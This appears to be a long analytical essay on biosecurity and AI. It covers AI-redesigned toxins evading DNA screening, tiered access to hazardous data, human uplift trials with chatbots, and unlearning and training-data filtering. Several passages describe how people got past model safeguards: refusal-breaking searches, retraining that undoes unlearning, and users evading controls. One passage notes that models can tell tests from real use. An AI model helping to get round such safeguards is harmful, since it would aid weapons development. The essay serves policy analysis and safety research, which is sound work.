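Screening also works well only if a dangerous protein resembles one already in the database. But protein-design programs can take the shape of a known protein and propose a different chain of amino acids that should fold the same way. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words and keeps the meaning.

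### Testing the screening software

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in autumn 2023. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used open-source programs to generate thousands of versions of one well-known toxin, and asked DNA suppliers to check whether their screening software would detect them. Almost all of the versions went undetected. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tried 10,000 of them. They went through "like a hot knife through butter", he told The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, for its article *Preventing the next bioweapon*.

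The software's makers had a fix within a week or two, but a fix for one toxin might not work for others. The team therefore chose 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and ten proteins from viruses. Wittmann explained the method on Microsoft's research podcast. For each protein, the team generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand altered versions, about 70,000 in all. Another program predicted how each version would fold, and the team scored the versions on the program's confidence in its prediction and on how closely the predicted shape matched the original. Versions that scored well on both measures were the most likely to work as the original did, so it was most important for the software to catch those.

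Before the fix, results varied between screening programs, and some flagged hardly any of these high-scoring versions. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that, after the fix, the programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. On average, about 3% still went undetected, and some programs may have missed more.

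The 97% is also a share of designs that looked plausible in computer simulations. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. A chain that folds correctly in a simulation may not fold correctly in a cell, or may fold correctly but be inactive. The detection rate for working toxins could therefore be higher or lower than 97%.

This gap matters less than the similar one in the 2022 study. Ekins and Urbina's critics wanted to know whether the molecules were a real threat, whereas the later team mainly claimed that screening software failed to recognise redesigned toxins. Testing the software was enough to establish that, and the software needs fixing even if some of the toxins would not work.

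The fix may not last. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, said on the podcast that the design programs in the study were already two years old and that he would like someone to repeat the test every six months. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), expects a harder problem once programs can design a protein for a chosen function without starting from a natural one. Screeners would then have no original to compare it with and would have to work out what it does. A specialist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, also called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge.

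### From a confidential report to tiered access

The first written account was an internal Microsoft report dated 27 October 2023, which Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* lists among the study's documents. At a workshop that month, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up a copy and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this." The team worked confidentially for ten months with screening companies, biosecurity organisations and officials, following the computer-security practice of fixing a flaw before disclosing it. Around July 2024, it told the members of the DNA companies' consortium about the flaw and where to get the updated software. In December, it posted a preprint that left out much of the data.

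Deciding what to publish took far longer than fixing the software, between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate. Some officials and biosecurity experts told the team that nobody could build defences without the information, while others said the possible consequences were so catastrophic that nobody should ever share it.

The Tech reported that *Science* rejected the first submission because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team had withheld details to keep malicious readers from reproducing it. The peer reviewers asked for some of those details.

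The team then asked what each piece of information would add for someone who could already download the design programs. Beal saw little point in hiding anything from people who could repeat the experiment in a few hours. "If someone is already in the room," he said, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them." By this test, the team could safely publish much more. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), the version that *Science* published in October 2025, contains much that the preprint had omitted.

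Three kinds of material stayed restricted. The altered sequences would save a malicious reader the work of generating them. A record of which sequences the software had flagged would be even more helpful, because it would show which ones it had missed. The team was also concerned that the complete code would let someone run the whole process without having to assemble it.

IBBIS keeps this material in separate tiers. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants state their identity, affiliation and plans, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said that IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and a chance to dispute them. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the danger subsides, and let another trusted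 organisation take over if IBBIS closes.

Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Tiered access provides a secure way to share details, which the American biosecurity board lacked during the bird flu dispute.

### Whether a restricted finding is public knowledge

Anyone can read the main claim of the *Science* paper, but scientists usually expect other competent people to be able to check published work without the authors' permission.

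Part of the study passes this test, because a protein engineer can download the same kind of design programs and generate new versions of a protein from scratch. It is harder to check how badly the old screening software performed, because the companies have since updated it and the record of what it missed is in the restricted tiers. Recalculating the 97% figure also requires the original sequences.

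Scientists already accept some evidence that most readers cannot see. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, told the National Academies workshop that journals let authors withhold details that would identify patients or reveal where endangered species live. Readers can trust a drug trial without seeing every patient's records if some independent researchers can examine them and report any errors.

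By that standard, the finding is public knowledge if sceptics can get access to the data and are free to publish their results. Alexanian's description of access is encouraging. She said that most people with a good reason should be able to get the data, and that the team had thought mainly about reasons to refuse an applicant. Whether sceptics can publish depends on how IBBIS applies the non-disclosure terms, which have to stop users from passing on the sequences. If the terms also stopped users from saying that the detection rate was wrong, they would protect the authors as well as the public.

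Another weakness is that IBBIS is not independent of the paper, which its technical lead, Alexanian, co-wrote. IBBIS therefore controls access to evidence that a critic would need to challenge her. It may still treat critics fairly, and Alexanian has publicly asked unsuccessful applicants to explain what went wrong. But a reviewing committee with no ties to the paper would be closer to the neutral third party that Paul Keim suggested after the botulinum toxin dispute.

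Alexanian calls the arrangement "open but not completely public", which is a fair description. The 2025 paper is much easier to check than the 2022 commentary, whose missing details only the reviewers saw, but harder to check than an ordinary paper. How much harder will depend on how many outsiders apply for access and get it.

### Gatekeeping, cost and unequal access

The best argument for the scheme is that the alternatives were worse. Full publication would have given an attacker ready-made tools and a list of what had worked, while a vaguer paper would have persuaded fewer people. Alexanian said that scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings, because the earlier warnings had included so little data.

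A barrier can also be useful without being impassable. Diane DiEuliis of the US National Defense University told the National Academies workshop that biosecurity policy had worked by placing many small hurdles in an attacker's way, which she compared to "death by a thousand paper cuts". Application forms and the screening of DNA orders are two such hurdles.

The April 2025 workshop, held six months before the *Science* paper appeared, dealt with how to publish computational biology. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) explains that existing safeguards focus on laboratories that handle physical materials. Journal editors therefore had little official guidance on studies done entirely on computers. Vinson, who co-chaired the meeting, said editors consult several experts in borderline cases, but "as journals, we don't really have a good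 general solution". She also thought publishers were poorly placed to work out who might misuse a paper.

Kenneth Oye of MIT was more satisfied with case-by-case judgement. He described how *Science* had limited what it printed about gene drives after its editor consulted outsiders, including federal law enforcement. A *Nature* editor decided against any limits on work on yeast that makes opiates. Oye thought this approach reasonable if the editors and authors were trustworthy. But he warned that restricting knowledge also keeps it from the editors and safety officers who need it to judge the next case.

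Other speakers doubted that anyone could restrict access well. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that sharing only with legitimate researchers was ideal but extremely difficult. She said the H5N1 flu now spreading among birds and cows had become hard to study, which explained some of the gaps in knowledge about it. Nandi Leslie of the defence company RTX said restrictions still had to let the wider community find errors in models and data.

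Steinn Sigurðsson, drawing on his experience with the preprint server arXiv, considered most restrictions futile because science moves so fast that they only delay the spread of information. The Paraphrase Project partly counters this view, since companies used a ten-month delay to improve their software. His objection is stronger against the permanent part of the scheme, because better design programs will make the restricted code and sequences less and less useful to an attacker. Unless IBBIS uses its power to release material, it will end up restricting access to things that anyone can reproduce.

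The scheme takes time and money, which limits how widely others can copy it. Microsoft's researchers could spend nearly two years negotiating and provide an endowment, but a university laboratory or a company the size of Ekins's could not. Later teams should find it easier because they can follow the example, and IBBIS is already discussing similar arrangements with other researchers. (Others have proposed tiers for the data used to train biological AI models.) Somebody still has to pay for the reviewing, and authors who cannot may have to either leave out details or publish dangerous ones.

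Access is also likely to be unequal, because an applicant should have an affiliation with a recognisable institution or a good explanation for lacking one. A scientist at a famous American university easily meets that requirement, but an independent researcher, or one at a little-known institute abroad, has to persuade a committee. Some of those outsiders, such as the developers of a new screening program, may need the data most. A rejected applicant can ask IBBIS to reconsider, but Microsoft's account mentions no appeal to anyone else.

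Tiered access at a journal also covers only what authors agree to keep off the internet. Feilim Mac Gabhann, of the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*, told the workshop that 98% of published studies in his field share their code, and researchers release models and data through public repositories that no journal controls. Alexanian wants AI developers who discover a way around the screening to be able to tell the companies before publishing anything.

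## Tests of whether chatbots help people make biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

Chatbots are much easier to use than the specialised design programs in the toxin studies, which few people know how to run. Earlier debates were mostly about whether to publish a particular document, such as a paper or a genome. A chatbot can collect facts from many harmless documents, put them in order, explain them to a beginner and suggest what to change when an experiment fails. Withholding any one of those documents would make little difference, so the hazard may come from the chatbot's help rather than from any single source.

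Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, tried to measure this kind of harm. They put 2,400 dangerous questions from 12 fields to 31 AI systems and scored each answer with the formula

$$S = H\cdot R\cdot\frac{E+N}{8}.$$

*H* is the severity of the possible harm, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the system refuses and 1 if it answers. *E* measures how practical the instructions are and *N* how much they add to what is publicly available, each from 1 to 4. An answer can score highly on *N* even if every fact in it is public, as long as the facts were hard to combine. Suppose a question has a severity of 5 and a fully practical answer, so *E* is 4. If the answer only repeats a textbook, *N* is 1 and the score is about 3.1. If it combines fragments from several fields into a plan that nobody had published, *N* can be 4, which raises the score to 5. Systems that search the web and write research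 reports scored 32% higher on average than ordinary chatbots.

These scores describe what a machine writes. To find out whether people can use it, researchers have to test people.

### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than a comparison group does without one. The comparison group can usually search the internet, because an attacker could do that anyway.

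Suppose 100 beginners use a chatbot and the internet to plan an experiment, and 40 produce a workable plan. Another 100 use the internet alone, and 30 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points. If the second group had used only a textbook, and 5 had succeeded, the same chatbot would appear to add 35 points.

The number of people matters as much as the baseline. With 10 people in each group, the same success rates would mean four successes in the chatbot group and three in the other. If the chatbot made no difference and everyone had a 30% chance of success, the chatbot group would have more successes about 40% of the time. With 100 people in each group, it would lead by ten or more only about 7% of the time.

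Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates both problems. In a trial with 20 participants, the company compared its new model with another AI model rather than with an internet search. The average scores were 0.4 and 6.6, but both medians were zero, so a few high scorers account for the gap. One argument for this baseline is that releasing a model may add little risk if a similar one is already available. But if every company compares its model only with the previous one, each increase can look small while the total advantage over an internet search keeps growing.

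### The first trials

In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and explained in outline how to make them from synthetic DNA. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) that the exercise had no control group. It showed that chatbots would discuss the subject with beginners, but it did not test what the same students could have found in an hour with a search engine.

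RAND added the missing comparison by randomly assigning teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. The trial had 15 teams of various types and used chatbots from the summer of 2023. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The *p*-value was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The participants used public versions of the chatbots, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial tested the companies' safeguards as well as the models' knowledge.

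In a trial it reported in January 2024, OpenAI avoided that problem by using a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. It recruited 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials were too small to rule out a modest effect, and they tested models that are now long out of date.

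### Beginners in a laboratory

Writing a plan does not require the manual skills that biologists learn in the lab. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study by Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done biology lab work tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, using either an AI model or only the internet for guidance. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only ten participants.

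*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, with the companies' safety filters turned off, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

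The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Other measures favoured the chatbots. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that chatbots reduced the chance of success.

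Far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if chatbots doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, so it is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

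The failed predictions are also a reason not to rely too much on expert opinion. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Some readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills that text cannot teach, and participants in both groups did rate YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot. Other readers thought the models of 2025 were not good enough.

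Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) supply evidence for the second view in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With others at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, they read the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing the right pieces of DNA, of whom only 12 assembled them correctly, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on lab work. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong pieces and used those. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

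Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the people with the wrong pieces might have failed in the lab anyway. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and answer badly worded questions better, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their explanation of what went wrong in 2025 is convincing, but testing their prediction would require repeating the trial.

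### Better answers without better plans

Tests on computers gave a more worrying result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of test questions to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. People with chatbots were about four times as accurate as people with the internet alone. Four of the test sets had expert scores for comparison, and people with chatbots beat the experts on three of them, though the experts had no chatbots and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The chatbots often did better on their own than when beginners used them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the companies' safeguards.

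The largest trial found no such advantage in planning a biological attack. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, recruited 527 people to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Of these, 45 used only the internet, 49 used an unreleased AI model from the start, and another 45 wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

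Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. They found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones, though the model may still have given a smaller benefit for biological weapons. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and on a retest the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

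A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That would explain why Zhang and colleagues' result differed from the laboratory trial's, but not why it differed from Amazon's, because writing a plan does not require a laboratory either. A more likely explanation is that many of the test questions had definite answers, which a chatbot could supply one at a time, and a mistake lost only one mark. Amazon's participants had to combine many answers into a convincing plan, which a single mistake could ruin.

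The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the replies. Anthropic's own tests support this. In a 2026 trial, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on planning and virology tasks with the company's models and 0.37 with the internet alone. However, no plan for a catastrophe was fully workable.

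Companies have had to act on this mixed evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to beginners. This standard requires much less evidence than proof of uplift, which is sensible given the possibility of a pandemic, though a small trial will seldom rule out such help. The report also warns that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities.

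### When the test is itself a hazard

The most direct test would be to see whether people with chatbots can build a biological weapon, but it would be dangerous and illegal. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing such weapons, and many countries make it a crime for anyone to do so. Gupta and colleagues therefore had experts estimate whether the plans would work, and accept that these estimates can never be as good as seeing someone carry out the plans.

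Researchers usually substitute a proxy task, a harmless exercise that requires similar skills. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial made a virus that carries a gene for a green fluorescent protein. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and split the work into separate tasks. A beginner who succeeded might therefore still be far from making a weapon. A more realistic proxy would give better evidence, but it would also bring participants closer to the real skill and make the detailed results more useful to an attacker.

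Although the trial used a harmless virus, Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to judge the risks of publishing, and the board approved publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a member on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the chatbots. A board without funders would have been more reassuring, but the trial's results were unflattering to the chatbots, which suggests that the companies did not control what it reported.

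Officials who know about past weapons programmes or foiled plots could say which steps real attackers failed at, and so which skills a proxy should test, but this knowledge is often classified and they cannot publish it. If they use it to design a test, they may not be able to publish the test either.

### Hiding the questions or the answers

Test questions can also be hazardous. A good question about a dangerous pathogen may reveal which technical problem matters, and its answer may solve it. Zhang and colleagues used both public and private test sets. The private ones included the Virology Capabilities Test, on which a leading model had beaten 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. Keeping test sets private also prevents cheating. A few participants in the study found questions from the public sets online, and a model may have been trained on published answers.

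Li and colleagues released the questions and code for SciHazard, so other researchers can rerun the test without asking permission. But many of the questions concern obstacles between a dangerous substance and a usable weapon, so publishing them could create an attention hazard by showing readers which problems are worth solving.

Paul Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a compromise in which researchers publish each test question with a hash of its correct answer instead of the answer itself. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text. Anyone can put the question to a model, hash its reply and check whether it matches the published hash, without being able to look up the answer.

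An attacker can recover a hashed answer by guessing. If the answer is one of 1,000 known organisms, an ordinary computer can find it by hashing all 1,000 names in a fraction of a second. A deliberately slow hash function helps. At one second per attempt, trying 1,000 names takes about 17 minutes, and trying a million possible answers takes more than 11 days. But an attacker who already has a good guess, perhaps from a chatbot, can confirm it in one attempt, so a malicious user could use the test to learn when to trust a model.

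Hashing also requires an exact match. "*E. coli*" and "*Escherichia coli*" name the same bacterium but produce different hashes, so the author has to specify the form of every answer in advance. The method suits short factual answers and cannot score a long plan or a laboratory experiment. It also doesn't hide the questions, so the author must still leave out any that are dangerous to ask in public.

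### Checking claims that rest on secret evidence

EFF complained that outsiders could not check OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2, and the same problem arises with tests of whether chatbots help people make biological weapons. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of AI companies' reports on chemical and biological tests, which found that no report met a proposed reporting standard.

Researchers can disclose how they ran a study without disclosing the hazardous material in it. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began and their statistical plan before they knew which participants had used chatbots. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which participants had produced them. These steps make it hard to choose a favourable result afterwards, and readers can check the registered plans.

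Even a well-run study can be misinterpreted. Rodriguez and colleagues found a new explanation for the laboratory result only because they could read the participants' conversations and notebooks. Competent outsiders with confidential access to data, as in IBBIS's scheme for the toxin data, can correct interpretations in this way without everything being put online.

Reports of actual misuse are harder to check because nobody can repeat them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In the section on hacking, Anthropic names malicious programs, describes how attackers used them and lists technical traces for others to look for. The biology section includes five cases and, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), does not name the people involved. In one case,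 someone asked Anthropic's model Claude to help write a grant application for research on how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic describes the aim of the research but not the method.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports this difference in the level of detail. Publishing the name of a malicious program helps defenders because companies can then search for the program and remove it. Most defenders could do nothing comparable with the details of a virus experiment.

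The cases are also open to interpretation, because research on a vaccine can look much like research on a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* that nobody announces a wish to build a weapon "in a comic book kind of way". According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic concluded that the cases showed that states of concern were linked to serious dual-use research and that the people doing it routinely evaded Anthropic's controls. It also concluded that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude had made worse.

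The National (2026) quotes a user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic had again said things "that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair. Anthropic chose the cases and describes them as notable rather than typical, so they don't show how common such misuse is. Warnings like this one, and the earlier one about GPT-2, can also be good publicity for the company that issues them.

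Before releasing the report, Anthropic showed it to at least one outsider, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank. He told The New York Times that the findings were "chilling" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). A stronger check than showing someone the report would be to let independent biologists read the conversations behind it in confidence and publish their own judgement of what the users were trying to do.

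The people in these cases also differ from those in most of the trials. Anthropic says it aimed its safeguards on older models mostly at beginners trying to recreate known weapons, because tests had shown that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user. Yet at least two of the five cases involved researchers who wanted help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Neither of the laboratory trials included trained biologists, who need less help than beginners and are better at noticing when a chatbot is wrong.

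## Proposals to keep dangerous data out of AI training, 2024 to 2026

Journals and governments restrict what people can read. By 2024, researchers were also asking what AI models should learn. A virologist may need a paper on how a virus evades immunity, and can still read it if a developer leaves it out of a general-purpose chatbot's training data. A chatbot trained on the paper may explain its contents to people who would never have found or understood the original.

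Developers have two main methods for limiting a model's dangerous knowledge. Data filtering removes selected material before training, and unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows selected knowledge. Biosecurity researchers have also proposed controlling some biological data at the source, before any developer can train on it.

These methods matter most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can at least monitor requests and block dangerous answers.

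### Unlearning and the WMDP test

Researchers who want to remove dangerous knowledge need a way to measure it, but a public test about real weapons would itself be hazardous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of something dangerous. For example, questions about published research on enhancing viruses stand in for knowledge of how to make a new one. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more looked for sensitive information in each biology and chemistry question. Esvelt, who had criticised the horsepox paper, was a co-author.

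A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one, because a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model that scores high may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method called RMU. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU corrupts these numbers when the text is about a hazardous subject. The researcher first collects two sets of text, one hazardous (biology papers, for instance) and one harmless (Wikipedia articles), and picks a random direction, *u*, in which to push the activations. Further training then adjusts the model to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the words in each set:

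$$\|M(x_f)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\|M(x_r)-M_0(x_r)\|^2.$$

*M* stands for the model's activations during unlearning and *M*₀ for those of the original model. The first term is small when hazardous text, *x_f*, produces activations close to *u* multiplied by a large number, *c*. These activations are meaningless, so later layers cannot use them. The second term is small when harmless text, *x_r*, produces the same activations as before. The number *α* is the weight given to preserving the model's other abilities.

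RMU cut the biology score of one open model, Yi-34B, from 75.3% to 30.7% and its cybersecurity score from 49.7% to 29%. Random guessing would score 25%, since each question has four choices. The model's average score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%, but the loss was greater in subjects close to the ones removed. A smaller model that Li and colleagues treated with RMU also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss. They suggested that companies give the public an unlearned model and let approved users, such as virologists, have the original.

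Unlearning held up well against attacks that changed only the wording of a request. An automated search for text that would defeat Yi-34B's refusals got hazardous answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. It holds up much less well when an attacker can retrain the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite a series of studies in which researchers undid such safeguards with a few hundred steps of further training or fewer. (In each step, the computer adjusts the model's weights slightly after processing a small batch of examples.)

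One reason may be that much of the knowledge remained in the models. RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that it might obscure knowledge more than remove it. The test scores also suggest this. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, which requires no knowledge of biology. The unlearned models scored only 31% to 34%, which scrambled activations would explain but ignorance alone would not.

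### Filtering before training

A model trained without hazardous material should have less hazardous knowledge to recover. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards.

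Their filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for key terms that an AI model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to the WMDP biology questions. The program accepted any document with fewer than two of these terms, which cleared about 92% of the training documents. In the second stage, a small AI classifier that the team had trained on examples of hazardous and harmless text judged the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

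In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, about one in twelve. In a milder version, it used the classifier in the last stage of training, when models see more specialised text. The keyword search had flagged 9.4% of the documents in that stage, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so filtering by keywords alone discards a good deal of harmless science.

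The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They scored no better than chance on a version of the hazardous biology test that prevented them from comparing the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were also too weak to be much use to a working biologist, so the experiment cannot show how much a leading model would lose from filtering.

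The filtered models resisted relearning the missing kind of biology even when the team retrained them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood. Li and colleagues had doubted that filtering would last, because an attacker could teach the model what it had missed. This result suggests that an attacker still can, but only with much more work.

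In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker will mainly struggle to find good material to train on. Even WMDP, a fairly harmless collection, was expensive to build, and a truly dangerous one would require rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not the documents they had filtered out, which would have saved an attacker some of the work of gathering material.

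Filtering also failed on an open-book test. The team put the relevant scientific abstract next to each multiple-choice question, and the filtered models did well. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up the information missing from its training. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's processing of hazardous text much as RMU does, did prevent models from using the abstracts. But none of the defences, even in combination, worked when the models were retrained and then given the open-book test.

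How much this weakness matters depends on who is using the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a document can read it without a model, so the uplift may be small. A beginner may still need the model to explain it. For closed models the weakness could be useful, because a company could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

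O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models false biology by having another AI rewrite the hazardous documents with errors. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that even incorrect text made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them pick out likely answers.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

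In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly three trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3.

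*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes test tasks that used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. One possible reason is that the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had already learned. That cannot be the whole explanation, because K3 solved only a third of the tasks, and the released model gained nearly 48 percentage points from further training that was supposed to contain no security material. Either the filter missed a lot of that material, or a model can learn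 most of what a hacker needs from ordinary programming practice.

Maier supports the second explanation. He reports that nobody at Moonshot had deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the ability grew as the model trained on a broad range of programming data. *Deep Ignorance* had suggested a similar limit. Filtering seems to work for precise facts found in only a few documents, such as details of a particular virus, but it works poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Finding software flaws is a skill rather than a tendency, but a model can apparently also learn it from many sources. Removing those sources would remove much of the programming data, and with it the programming ability that is many people's main reason for using the model.

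Maier describes Moonshot's aim as keeping freely available models from advancing what AI can do in hacking. Moonshot did not claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless, but said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. That argument is stronger for software than for biology, because programmers can patch the flaws they find. Other open models also limit what one company can achieve by restricting its own. By Moonshot's count, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the same tasks, more than K3.1 Pro did after the cuts.

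### Five levels for new biological data

Filtering has also had some success with models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. But when other researchers trained it further on sequences from those viruses, it became better at this and at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity.

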